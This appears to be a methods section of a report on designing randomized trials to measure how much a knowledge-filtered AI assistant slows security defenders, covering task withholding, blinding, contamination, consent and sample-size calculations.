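### METR's trials with software developers

The best model for task-level assignment is the trial by Becker and colleagues, in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks and took 19% longer when they could use AI. The tasks were real bug reports and feature requests from software projects that the developers had worked on for five years on average. Each developer listed tasks, breaking up any that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the developer made these forecasts, a simulated coin flip determined whether AI was allowed on each task.

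Fixing the tasks before the coin flip matters because AI can change how people divide up their work. If a developer with AI splits one job into three, counting finished jobs would make her look more productive even though she had done no extra work. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Most of them recorded their screens, which let the researchers check compliance, and the researchers labeled 143 hours of the recordings in detail to see how people spent their time.

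METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). METR considers these data very weak evidence of how much AI helped, because so many developers avoided working without it.

Some developers refused to join. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% told METR when asked that they had kept certain tasks out of the study. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand, and another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. A participant in the original trial also recalls, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, holding back tasks that felt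 too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

Withholding tasks from a trial can hide most of an assistant's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. The true average saving is 26%. If she withholds those four, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

### Does giving everyone an assistant solve the problem?

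A trial that compares two assistants removes the main reason for refusing to take part, because nobody has to work without AI. But a malware analyst may still decline if she learns that one assistant lacks knowledge of attack techniques, particularly if she already uses an unrestricted model every day. If she joins and can choose her own tasks, she may submit only those that either assistant could handle. The trial would then miss the people and tasks most affected by filtering, and would underestimate how much filtering reduces productivity.

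Fixed tasks largely prevent the second problem, and METR lists them among its options for future studies. They also suit defenders because an employer is unlikely to let staff use a possibly weaker assistant on a real intrusion. Participants can still abandon a fixed task halfway through, but researchers will know which task it was and which assistant the person had.

Giving each person one assistant for the whole trial also stops people from picking tasks according to the assistant they might get. METR warns that this design makes people more likely to stay out of the study, because they risk getting the condition they dislike for every task. It suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. A defender who would refuse to work with a filtered assistant for two months might agree to do so for two days.

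The difficulty returns in full if the trial includes an arm without AI. Researchers could keep that arm short and give its participants fixed tasks. They should also ask people who decline the trial how much they rely on AI for hazard-dependent work. If those who decline rely on it much more than those who accept, the trial probably underestimates the loss.

METR also found that some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and then had trouble saying how long the original task had taken. Giving every arm an assistant would not solve this problem. A defender trial should have participants do one task at a time, or record their active time separately from the time they spend waiting.

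### Differences in AI skill

One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected someone new to generative AI to gain little from it at first, but perhaps a good deal after six months of practice. In a defender trial, participants' skill with AI, like their professional expertise, could raise or lower the measured loss.

The interviewees suggested four ways to handle differences in participants' skill with AI: selecting participants by skill, balancing skill between the arms, training everyone, and adjusting for skill in the analysis. Balancing is the safest for most trials. If 20 of 60 analysts use AI every day, researchers can randomize those 20 separately so that each arm gets ten. Selecting only skilled users would make the groups more uniform, but the result would not apply to the many defenders who are still learning.

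Even experienced users need some training. In Becker and colleagues' trial, 93% of the developers had used tools such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor, the code editor the researchers supplied. The researchers gave live training and checked that each developer could use Cursor to edit files, accept changes and undo them. A defender trial could do the same with practice tasks that don't depend on hazard knowledge, so that everyone learns the software without learning anything about the filter. The training should bring participants to the level of skill that defenders normally have at work.

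### Keeping outside tools out

Contamination is a serious risk when participants come from a verification program, because they have another capable assistant at work and may be in the habit of using it.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described several safeguards. Researchers can supply restricted laptops, block AI websites on the network and monitor what participants use. To stop people from sharing answers, they can recruit from many workplaces or run the arms at different times. After the study, they can offer an "amnesty" in which participants can admit without penalty to breaking the rules. No single measure is enough. A screen recording, for example, won't show a participant using her phone.

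Pay can make cheating more or less likely. A bonus for accurate work encourages participants to take the tasks seriously, but it also gives those with the weaker assistant a reason to seek help elsewhere. Researchers could pay part of the fee for following the rules and ensure that no one loses money by admitting a violation afterward.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as an outside tool. Becker and colleagues allowed search engines in both conditions, even though some use AI internally. In a defender trial, an AI-written summary in the search results could supply the knowledge that the filter removed. Researchers should turn off these summaries if they can.

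These strict controls make the trial less like a real workplace, but they let it estimate how much filtering slows defenders who have no other assistant. That estimate is more useful to a developer, because other companies may filter their models too. An employer deciding whether to buy a filtered assistant might prefer to know how staff perform when they can use any assistant they like, which would require a separate arm.

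### Dropout and analysis by assigned arm

Like unfinished tasks, dropout can hide a loss, because the people who leave the filtered arm may be those whom the assistant slowed most. Researchers should compare dropout between the arms, ask people why they left, and pay them to complete a few final tasks even if they have stopped attending regular sessions. If results are still missing, researchers can give more weight to the remaining participants who resemble those who left. This works only if they have measured the traits that made people leave, which is harder for impatience with a poor assistant than for years of experience.

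The main analysis should keep everyone in their assigned arm. Becker and colleagues likewise kept each task in its assigned condition, even though developers were free not to use AI on tasks where it was allowed. Removing analysts who secretly use another assistant would undo the random assignment, because they are probably the ones the filtered assistant has helped least.

If researchers know how many people broke the rules, they can estimate the effect on those who kept to them without removing anyone:

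Adjusted time ratio = exp(log of measured time ratio ÷ share of filtered arm that kept to the rules)

Suppose the measured ratio is 1.16 and a fifth of the filtered arm admits under the amnesty to having used a full-knowledge model throughout. The log of 1.16 is about 0.148, and dividing it by 0.8, the share who reported no violation, gives 0.186, or a ratio of about 1.20. This assumes that everyone in the other arm followed the rules, and that people who switched worked as fast as if they had been given the full-knowledge assistant from the start. The adjusted ratio will be too high if they first lost 20 minutes to the filtered assistant, and too low if some rule-breakers didn't admit it.

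## Keeping participants and graders blind

In a trial of AI against no AI, participants always know which arm they are in. Hong and colleagues judged it infeasible to hide this from participants in the Active Site trial. When both arms have an assistant, researchers can try to blind participants, which means keeping them from learning which assistant they have. Blinding matters because people may work differently if they believe they have the weaker tool.

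### How beliefs change the way people work

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge job applications and told those with AI how accurate it was. Recruiters whose AI was right 75% of the time spent about 30 seconds on each application, compared with about 19 seconds for those whose AI was right 85% of the time and about 20 for those without AI. The recruiters with the weaker AI also made slightly better judgments, mainly because the experienced ones among them did. If defenders reacted the same way, the time ratio would be about 1.6, and researchers might attribute the extra time to missing knowledge when it came from extra checking. The recruiters had also practiced with AI tools that actually differed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of being told how accurate the AI was.

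An expert who thinks she has the weaker assistant might instead stop using it. Suppose a malware analyst needs 60 minutes for a task with the full-knowledge assistant, 66 with the filtered one and 90 with neither. If she gives up on her assistant after 5 minutes and works alone, she takes 95 minutes. Researchers can look for both reactions in records of active time, questions asked and revisions made, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends collecting.

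Belief alone has a less certain effect. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), researchers gave people word puzzles and falsely told some that an AI was helping. Those people expected to do better and still thought so afterward. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), von Felten, Müller and Schöning had 28 students use the same computer mouse under three descriptions, two of which claimed AI support. The students expected the "AI" mouse to improve their performance, but they were no faster or more accurate with it. Belief may matter more for an analyst, who can choose how many of an assistant's claims to check, than in a pointing task, which leaves little room for judgment.

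Researchers can't count on careful wording to cancel these expectations. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, told some participants that an AI would make them worse at recognizing letters, but those participants still expected to do well with it.

### What gives the assistant away

In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) gave cardiologists 3,495 heart scans without telling them whether an AI or a technician had made the first measurement. The cardiologists identified the source correctly for 32% of scans and wrongly for 24%, and were unsure about the rest. A defender would have many more clues, because she can question her assistant for hours, while the cardiologists saw only a finished measurement.

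| Clue | Countermeasure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Match how often the assistants refuse, and use the same wording | They may still refuse different questions |
| Notices that a weaker model is answering | Hide the notice | Participants can't react as they would at work |
| Gaps in knowledge | Give each person only one assistant, and warn everyone that it makes mistakes | Experts can still test it |
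| Speed | Hold every answer for the same minimum time | The wait lengthens tasks in both arms and pulls the time ratio toward 1.00 |
| Style | Give both models the same instruction training and answer format | A strict format may remove useful detail |
| Name and appearance | Use one website and one neutral name | The assistant may reveal its identity when asked |

Names are the easiest clue to remove. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) notes that developers use labels such as "pro", "mini" and "flash" to signal a model's quality, and argues that such signals can influence users' judgments. Even "Assistant B" might suggest second best, so both arms should see the same name. All arms can also use the same website, as in Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which gave more than 500 professionals either one of 13 models or no AI.

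Matching the style of two tools' output can mean holding back the better tool. The AI in He and colleagues' study could have measured every heartbeat in a scan, but they showed only one so that its work would look like a technician's. If researchers shortened a full-knowledge assistant's answers to match a filtered one's, they might remove the same details that filtering withholds from defenders. They should match only features unrelated to hazard knowledge, such as headings and fonts.

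If the trial includes a classifier-blocked assistant, its fallback notices can unblind participants. A vaccine researcher who sees one in Anthropic's Fable 5 may reword her question or look elsewhere. Hiding the notice would keep her blind but take away that choice, so the trial would no longer test the product people use. It is probably better to keep the notices and accept that participants in this arm will know which assistant they have.

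Gaps in knowledge are the hardest clue to deal with, because they are what the trial is studying. Suppose the full-knowledge assistant gets 20% of hazard questions wrong and the filtered one gets 50% wrong. After one wrong answer, an analyst who knew these rates, could recognize wrong answers and had no other clue would be 71% sure she had the filtered assistant. After three wrong answers out of four, she would be 91% sure. Most participants won't know the rates, but an expert can still test an assistant by asking about an attack she has investigated herself. In a crossover trial, she can ask both assistants the same question. So blinding will probably weaken as the trial goes on, however well the researchers match everything else.

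### Testing whether the blinding worked

Researchers can ask participants which assistant they think they have, how sure they are and why, and should ask at least twice. In *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy*, patients guessed in weeks 3 and 7 whether their device was real, and gave their reasons. A defender trial could ask after the practice tasks, which don't need hazard knowledge, and again after the last task. If participants can already tell the assistants apart after practice, the cause is something other than missing hazard knowledge, such as a difference in speed or a careless remark by staff. If they can tell only at the end, they probably worked it out from the assistant's answers.

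The usual measure of blinding is Bang's index, which researchers calculate separately for each arm:

Blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ everyone asked in that arm

The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance. Suppose the filtered arm has 40 people, of whom 22 guess correctly, 10 guess wrongly and 8 say they don't know. The index is (22 − 10) / 40, or 0.30. The two groups in He and colleagues' study scored 0.075 and 0.088, so the participants in this example are much less blind than the cardiologists were.

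Researchers often treat values between −0.2 and 0.2 as good blinding, and some allow 0.3. But with 40 people, the 95% interval for this example runs from about 0.04 to 0.56, so the blinding could be nearly perfect or very poor. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, advise relying on the estimate and its interval more than on cutoffs.

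The index for one arm can also mislead on its own. If 22 of the 40 people in the full-knowledge arm also guess "filtered" and 10 guess "full-knowledge", that arm's index is −0.30. People in both arms then have the same beliefs, perhaps because they have all heard about filtering, so those beliefs can't explain a difference between the arms. If 22 instead guess correctly and 10 guess wrongly, both indices are 0.30, and participants can tell the assistants apart.

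In *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) therefore prefer to compare the arms directly, subtracting the share who guess "filtered" in one arm from the share in the other. With the "don't know" answers split evenly, the result is 0.65 − 0.65 = 0 in the first case and 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 in the second.

Petroff and colleagues would also drop the "don't know" option, because its popularity depends on how staff ask the question. In one trial of a heart procedure, 29% of patients chose it at one site and 72% at another. A defender trial could offer the option and then ask those who choose it for their best guess.

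Researchers should treat comparisons of results by what people guessed as descriptive, because the results may have influenced the guesses. In He and colleagues' trial, cardiologists guessed the source of each measurement after finishing the scan. When they were unsure, they changed the AI's measurements by 1.9 percentage points on average and the technicians' by 3.6. When they guessed "AI", they changed them by 3.6 and 3.8. Suspicion may have made them harsher on the AI, but a measurement that needed a lot of correction may also have influenced the guess. Similarly, defenders whose work went badly may guess "filtered" for that reason.

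### Is reacting to an ignorant assistant a bias or a real cost?

An analyst may notice that her assistant knows little about attacks and start checking everything it tells her. Paskov and colleagues say the central choice in interpreting these trials is whether to treat such behavior as an error to remove or as part of realistic AI use.

One view is that participants' reactions to an assistant they suspect is filtered are a source of bias. People in a trial know that researchers are comparing assistants, so they watch for signs of the worse one, and some may want the trial to show that filtering does harm. An analyst at work has less reason to react this way. On this view, a developer who wants to know how much the missing facts slow defenders should keep these reactions out of the result.

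The other answer is that the extra checking is one of the ways filtering slows defenders down. An analyst who uses a filtered assistant every day will learn its weaknesses and spend time checking its answers because of them. She may also know about the filter from the start, because several developers have mentioned filtering publicly. A trial that hid the filter perfectly would therefore test conditions that few defenders work under.

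The second answer is more persuasive for what defenders work out from the assistant's responses, since they would notice the same things in their ordinary jobs, than for what they learn from a label or study staff. Researchers can measure the effect of being told by adding a group that is given the filtered assistant and told that it is filtered. The table shows invented results.

| Group | Typical time | Completeness |
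|---|---|---|
| Full-knowledge assistant, not told | 60 minutes | 85% |
| Filtered assistant, not told | 66 minutes | 78% |
| Filtered assistant, told | 72 minutes | 82% |

Comparing the first two groups gives a time ratio of 1.10, which includes any reaction to gaps that people noticed themselves. The last two groups have the same assistant, so the extra 6 minutes comes from being told about the filter. People who were told also recovered 4 of the 7 percentage points of completeness lost to filtering, so telling them may be worth the extra time. A developer that plans to announce its filter should pay most attention to the group that was told. Ideally, its trial would also include a group that knows it has the full-knowledge assistant, because those people might check less.

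This design can't remove the suspicions of people who weren't told which assistant they had. To isolate the effect of belief, researchers would have to tell some people with the full-knowledge assistant that it was filtered. That would be a lie, and defenders and their employers might refuse to take part in later trials once they learned of it.

### Blinding graders and analysts

Even when participants know their arm, researchers can hide it from the people who judge the results. Hong and colleagues hid it from the investigator, the statistician, the data analysts and all study staff except two coordinators. Each participant had a random code for submitting samples and a separate nickname, such as "Wise Wolf", for daily activities. The two coordinators collected the samples but had no part in designing the study, assessing the samples or analyzing the data. They mixed samples from both arms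 into batches so nobody could infer the arm from when a sample arrived. The team also wrote its analysis plan and code before learning who was in which arm.

A defender trial could copy most of this. One person would hold the list of assignments, and the analysts would see only "arm X" and "arm Y" until they had finished their code. Anyone who reads the chat logs or answers participants' technical questions may work out which arm a participant is in, so those people shouldn't grade.

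Written reports are harder to disguise than laboratory samples. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends removing metadata, shuffling the order and using graders with no other role in the study. Researchers should also remove any mention of the assistant, but shouldn't rewrite the reports to sound alike, because this could add or remove errors. Blind grading has worked for longer documents. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 participants spent up to three months carrying out research ideas, and neither they nor the reviewers of their papers knew whether an AI or a human expert had proposed them.

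A grader may still guess the arm from what a report leaves out, so researchers should ask graders for their guesses too and examine each grader separately. In *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back*, the assessors' overall blinding indices were 0.09 and −0.10, close to chance. But one assessor answered "I do not know" every time, and another scored 0.27 for treated participants and −0.23 for the others, which means they tended to guess "treated" regardless of arm.

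### Consent and debriefing

Researchers can conceal the assignment without deceiving anyone if participants agree to it beforehand. They could explain in the consent form that the assistant has two versions, which may differ in their coverage of some security topics, and that participants won't learn which one they had until the trial ends. They should also warn participants not to rely on the assistant's answers in their real work. Hong and colleagues obtained written consent and stressed in their recruitment materials that anyone could withdraw without losing pay for time already spent. As with vetting, people who won't accept not knowing which version they have should drop out before random assignment.

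The consent form has to be honest without helping participants identify their assistant. If it listed the filtered topics, participants could ask about them to find out which version they had. But mentioning only "two versions of an assistant" would be too vague, because a defender could reasonably want to know that one version may lack knowledge she depends on. An ethics committee should approve the wording, and a few defenders in the pilot could say whether they would have felt misled.

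Von Felten and colleagues deceived their participants. They staged a setup error to make the fake AI more believable, and told participants the truth only at the end. A defender trial doesn't need these steps unless researchers misinform a group about its assistant.

At the end, researchers should collect the final guesses and then tell each participant which assistant she had. They should also correct any serious errors it gave her, because a malware analyst who learned something false about an attack might act on it at work. Those corrections could give away the answers to colleagues who haven't finished the same tasks, so the safest plan is to schedule everyone from one workplace close together and debrief them as soon as the last person finishes. If an error is dangerous enough to affect real work before then, researchers should correct it at once and accept the loss of some data.

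## How many participants and tasks are needed

Researchers use a power calculation to decide how large a trial should be. Power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists, and most researchers aim for at least 80%. The calculation depends on how much people and tasks vary. Nobody has measured this variation for defenders using two matched assistants, so the example below uses assumed values.

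Suppose malware analysts each complete eight hazard-dependent tasks, and researchers again compare the logarithms of their times. Analysts' typical log times have a standard deviation (SD) of 0.45, so an analyst one SD slower than average takes 57% longer. Each analyst's log times also vary from task to task with an SD of 0.60, so a task one SD slower than usual for her takes 82% longer.

### Sample size for a difference in speed

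If each analyst has only one assistant, the formula follows in five steps:

1. Averaging an analyst's eight log times shrinks the variation between her tasks but not the difference between her and other analysts. The variance (the SD squared) of her average is 0.45² + 0.60² / 8, or 0.2475.
2. With n analysts in each arm, the difference between the arms' averages has a variance of 2 × 0.2475 / n. The square root of that is the standard error.
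3. In a two-sided 5% test, researchers declare a difference if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.
4. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all trials would miss it by chance. For 80% to detect it, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total.
5. Setting the log of the time ratio equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

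n per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × (between-person SD² + within-person SD² ÷ tasks per person) ÷ (log of time ratio)²

For a 20% slowdown, the log of 1.20 is about 0.182, and n is 7.84 × 2 × 0.2475 / 0.0332, or about 117 per arm. For a 10% slowdown, n is about 428 per arm, or 856 people in total. Halving the slowdown nearly quadruples the trial because the formula divides by the square of the effect. A trial of 856 people would be unusually large for this field, since only three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had more than 1,000 participants.

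Giving each analyst more tasks helps only a little. Even with unlimited tasks per analyst, the trial would need 96 people per arm to detect a 20% slowdown, because some analysts are faster than others. It is more effective to measure their speed before assigning assistants and adjust for it in the analysis, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends. If a few practice tasks accounted for half of the between-person variance, the number of people needed per arm would fall from 117 to 70.

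A crossover design removes these differences in general speed, but filtering may slow some people more than others. Suppose this effect has an SD of 0.15 on the log scale. If the average slowdown is 20%, about two-thirds of analysts then have a true slowdown between 3% and 39%. With four tasks on each assistant:

People in total = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (effect SD² + within-person SD² ÷ 4 + within-person SD² ÷ 4) ÷ (log of time ratio)²

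The middle term is 0.15² + 0.09 + 0.09, or 0.2025.

| Design | To detect a 20% slowdown | To detect a 10% slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant per person, eight tasks | 117 per arm, 234 in total | 428 per arm, 856 in total |
| Both assistants, four tasks with each | 48 in total | 175 in total |

The crossover needs about a fifth as many people if little of what they learn from one assistant carries over to their work with the other.

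Researchers should recruit more analysts than the formula gives, to allow for dropout and contamination. If 15% of analysts drop out, researchers need to recruit 57 to finish with 48. If contamination from secret use of other assistants shrinks the measured log effect by a fifth, the trial needs 75 analysts instead of 48.

A trial that is too small can also exaggerate the effect it measures. Suppose filtering really slows analysts by 10%, but researchers recruit only 48 people for the crossover. They have a 31% chance of a significant result, which requires a measured slowdown of at least 14%. Anyone who read only the significant trials would therefore overestimate the slowdown. *Principles and Guidelines* warns of this problem, known as the winner's curse, and advises planning for a modest effect of 0.3 to 0.4 SDs when earlier trials offer no guide. In the design with one assistant per person,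 a 20% slowdown is 0.37 SDs, which is within that range, but a 10% slowdown is only 0.19.

### Sample size for accuracy and completeness

For decisions that are either right or wrong, the formula is:

n per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct decisions with the two assistants. If analysts are right 80% of the time with the full-knowledge assistant and 70% with the filtered one, n is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 291 cases per arm.

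Those cases have to be independent, but eight decisions by the same analyst are correlated, because a careful analyst tends to get most of them right. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the number of cases by 1 + (cases per analyst − 1) × correlation. With eight cases per analyst and a correlation of 0.10, the multiplier is 1.7, and the trial needs about 495 cases, or 62 analysts, per arm.

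Measuring missed threats requires far more cases, because only those that contain a threat count. If one alert in ten is a real attack, analysts in each arm have to judge about 2,910 alerts to encounter 291 attacks. Researchers can reduce that number by including a higher proportion of attacks than a real queue would contain, but analysts who notice may become unusually suspicious.

The same kind of formula works for completeness scores as for time, without the logarithms. If analysts' average scores have an SD of 15 percentage points, detecting a loss of 5 points takes about 142 people per arm. A trial large enough to detect a 20% slowdown could therefore miss a loss of completeness that matters to an employer.

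### Tasks are a sample too

The speed figures so far apply only to the eight tasks in the trial. A developer wants to know about the thousands of other tasks that analysts do, and filtering will slow some tasks more than others. Suppose the effect varies across tasks with an SD of 0.20 on the log scale. If the average slowdown is 20%, the true effect would be between a 2% speedup and a 47% slowdown for about two-thirds of tasks.

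Eight tasks drawn from that range could easily be harder or easier for the filtered assistant than most. In a crossover where everyone does all eight, the variance of the estimated effect has two parts:

Variance = 0.2025 ÷ number of people + 0.20² ÷ number of tasks

Recruiting more people shrinks only the first part. Even with unlimited people, the standard error is 0.20 / √8, or 0.071. A 20% slowdown is 2.58 standard errors, 0.62 more than the 1.96 required, so the probability of detecting it (the power) is about 73%. Power is 48% with 48 people, compared with the 80% calculated with the earlier formula, and 70% with 480 people. The 73% is itself optimistic because, with only eight tasks, researchers must also estimate the variation between tasks from very little data. A test that allows for this has a maximum power of about 60%.

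Researchers can solve the problem by writing a larger pool of tasks and giving each analyst eight of them, balanced so that every task appears equally often with each assistant.

| Tasks in the pool | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 8 | No number is enough |
| 10 | 862 |
| 12 | 225 |
| 16 | 117 |
| 24 | 79 |
| 48 | 60 |

Once a trial has eight tasks, writing four more is a better use of money than recruiting hundreds of people. The 16 developers in Becker and colleagues' study worked on 246 different tasks, so no single task could affect the result much.

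Experimental psychologists have studied the same problem with words and pictures instead of tasks. *Power contours* (2019) notes that when each trial uses a different example, the number of examples and the variation between them limit power even with infinitely many participants. In *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024), simulations of online experiments on word production gave more than 80% power for one effect with 90 items and 45 participants. With 20 items, power stayed below 60% even with 96 participants.

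Ignoring the variation between tasks can also produce false positives. Suppose filtering has no effect on average, but its effect varies across tasks, again with an SD of 0.20. If researchers test eight tasks on 48 people and analyze the data as if no other tasks existed, they will report a significant overall effect about 18% of the time instead of 5%. With 480 people, the figure rises to about 58%. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), this error rate can approach 100% as participants are added. The paper recommends a statistical model that treats both participants and stimuli as samples. Researchers can use such a model even if they didn't draw the tasks perfectly at random, as long as they accept that they could have chosen others.

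They could instead limit their claim to those eight tasks, and the simpler analysis would then be correct, but the result would be of little use to a developer. For the same reason, someone repeating a defender trial should write new tasks as well as recruit new people. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues for this in psychology and adds that the new sample of stimuli must often be larger than the original.

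Researchers also have to choose how many tasks to give each person. *Power contours* suggests expressing the cost of recruiting someone as a number of trials, then choosing the combination with the lowest total cost that still gives 80% power. Suppose recruiting and vetting an analyst costs as much as four tasks, and the task pool is large enough for variation between tasks to be negligible. Forty-eight people doing eight tasks each cost the equivalent of 576 tasks, or 48 × (8 + 4). Twenty-seven people doing 16 tasks each cost 540, or 27 × (16 + 4). The saving is small, and fatigue might cancel it, but the case for longer sessions is stronger if vetting is expensive.

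### Sample size for showing that a loss is small

For a non-inferiority trial, researchers can use the same formulas but replace the log of the time ratio with the gap between the margin and the ratio they expect:

Gap = log of margin − log of expected time ratio

If the margin is 1.10 and filtering has no effect, the crossover needs 175 people, the same as for detecting a 10% slowdown. But a filter that removes useful knowledge probably slows people down a little. The trial needs 368 people if the true ratio is 1.03, and 735 if the ratio is 1.05. Researchers who plan for a ratio of exactly 1.00 will often fail to show that an acceptable filter is acceptable. A stricter margin of 1.08 also raises the number, to 269 people if filtering has no effect.

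These figures again leave out the variation between tasks. If the effect varies between tasks with an SD of 0.20, the trial needs at least 35 tasks to reach 80% power for a margin of 1.10, however many people take part. With 70 tasks, it needs about 346 people. A small trial could plausibly show that a filter seriously harms productivity, but a developer needs a large one to show that its filter does almost no harm.

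### A stricter threshold for new claims

*Principles and Guidelines* proposes that researchers require p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new causal claims about AI. The reasons it gives are that the field is young, that researchers can analyze their data in many ways, and that early false results could influence later studies and deployment decisions. It allows a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

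With the stricter threshold, 1.96 in the formula becomes 2.81. The crossover design then needs about 82 people instead of 48 to detect a 20% slowdown, and the design with one assistant per person needs 199 per arm instead of 117. If researchers adopt the threshold but keep 48 people in the crossover, power falls from 80% to 50%.

Whether to use the stricter threshold depends on which mistake would do more damage. A false finding that filtering slows defenders might lead a developer to leave dangerous text in its training data, while a missed slowdown might leave hospitals and health agencies with worse assistants for years. The stricter threshold makes the first mistake less likely but the second more likely, unless the trial is larger. In a non-inferiority trial, it guards against wrongly approving a harmful filter, which is a stronger reason to use it. Either way, researchers should report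 the exact p-value and the confidence interval so readers can apply their own standard.

### Why Active Site's trial was too small

The Active Site trial shows how a careful sample-size calculation can fail. Using pilot simulations, Hong and colleagues assumed a success rate for each task in the main three-task sequence and some correlation between two of the tasks. From these assumptions, they estimated that 18.8% of novices in the internet arm and 40.4% in the AI arm would complete the sequence. Detecting that difference with a one-sided 5% test and 90% power required about 75 people per arm. They aimed for 160 people in total to allow for dropout and enrolled 153.

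At the assumed rates, about 45 people in the two arms would have completed the sequence, but only nine did. A trial that counts successes provides very little information when there are so few successes, however many people take part. Hong and colleagues calculated afterward that they had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds of success and only 36% to detect a doubling. By the formula for proportions, detecting a doubling with 90% power would have required about 440 people per arm.

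Other forecasts were closer but still too high. In a companion study, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted success rates of 12% and 27% for the two arms. A trial designed around those rates would have needed about 116 people per arm. The assumptions about individual tasks were also wrong. The simulations assumed that AI would raise success by 27 percentage points in DNA assembly and only 5 points in cell culture. In the trial, the AI arm led by more than 13 points in cell culture but fell behind in final completion of DNA assembly, the only one of 22 steps where it did so.

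Hong and colleagues conclude that future studies may need larger pilots or more time for participants to finish. Small pilots give very imprecise estimates of the success rate. If 2 of 10 participants succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 51%, compared with 10% to 35% if 8 of 40 succeed.

A defender trial that measures time and completeness is less exposed to this problem, because nearly every participant contributes a useful result. But choosing its sample size requires knowing the standard deviations. Suppose researchers run the crossover with 12 pilot participants and estimate that it needs 48 people. Given the 95% interval for the variation between people, the right number could be from 24 to 138. With 30 pilot participants, the range narrows to 31 to 87.

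A pilot that uses only the full-knowledge assistant, which is the safest way to choose tasks, can't show how much the effect of filtering varies between people or tasks. Researchers have to assume how much it varies and should calculate the sample size for several assumed values. They can also check the spread of results halfway through the main trial, without looking at which assistant did better, and recruit more people under a rule they wrote beforehand.

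### Pooling results across tasks

When a trial has too little data on each task, researchers can combine the tasks in a Bayesian model. The model starts with a range of plausible effects, called a prior, and updates it with the data. Partial pooling also treats the tasks as related and moves each task's estimate toward the average of all of them, with imprecise estimates moving the most.

Suppose the average time ratio is 1.20 and, as before, the effects vary between tasks with an SD of 0.20. One task has a measured ratio of 1.60, but few analysts completed it, so its standard error is 0.30 on the log scale. The task's own data get a weight of 0.20² / (0.20² + 0.30²), or 31%, and its estimate falls to 1.31. If many analysts had completed it and the standard error were 0.05, the weight would be 94% and the estimate would fall only to about 1.57.

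Pooling tasks can change a trial's conclusion. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five Active Site tasks, the ratio of success rates for the main sequence rose from the measured 0.79 to an estimated 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped. The estimate rose because it also drew on tasks where the AI arm did better. This is reasonable if results on cell culture help predict how much AI helps with DNA assembly. They may not, because the AI models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues also tried three other statistical models, which gave similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks.

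In a defender trial, researchers should pool hazard-dependent tasks separately from control tasks, which would otherwise pull the estimated slowdown on hazard-dependent work toward zero. They should also choose the prior before seeing results and show how the conclusions change under a more skeptical one. Pooling makes better use of eight tasks, but it can't remove the uncertainty about how well those tasks represent others.

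### Several outcomes and subgroups

A trial that tests speed, accuracy and completeness separately has three chances of a false positive. If the outcomes are independent and filtering has no effect, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 14%. With 36 comparisons, it is 84%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With three tests, the crossover trial then needs 64 participants instead of 48.

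Hong and colleagues made no such correction for their secondary outcomes, arguing that each task reflects a distinct laboratory skill and that a correction would be too conservative. This is defensible when readers want a separate answer about each skill. A critic who planned to claim that filtering harms defenders if any one of three outcomes was significant would need the correction.

When speed, accuracy and completeness must all stay within their margins, researchers need no correction for multiple tests. However, a harmless filter with an 80% chance of passing each test has only a 51% chance of passing all three if the outcomes are independent. To restore the overall chance to 80%, each test needs about 93% power. For a time margin of 1.10 and no true effect, this raises the required sample from 175 people to 262, and accuracy or completeness may need more.

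Comparing subgroups requires even more participants. For example, researchers may want to know whether filtering slows new analysts more than experienced ones. If each group contains half the participants, the variance of its estimate doubles, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people, as *Principles and Guidelines* also notes. The crossover would need 192 participants instead of 48.

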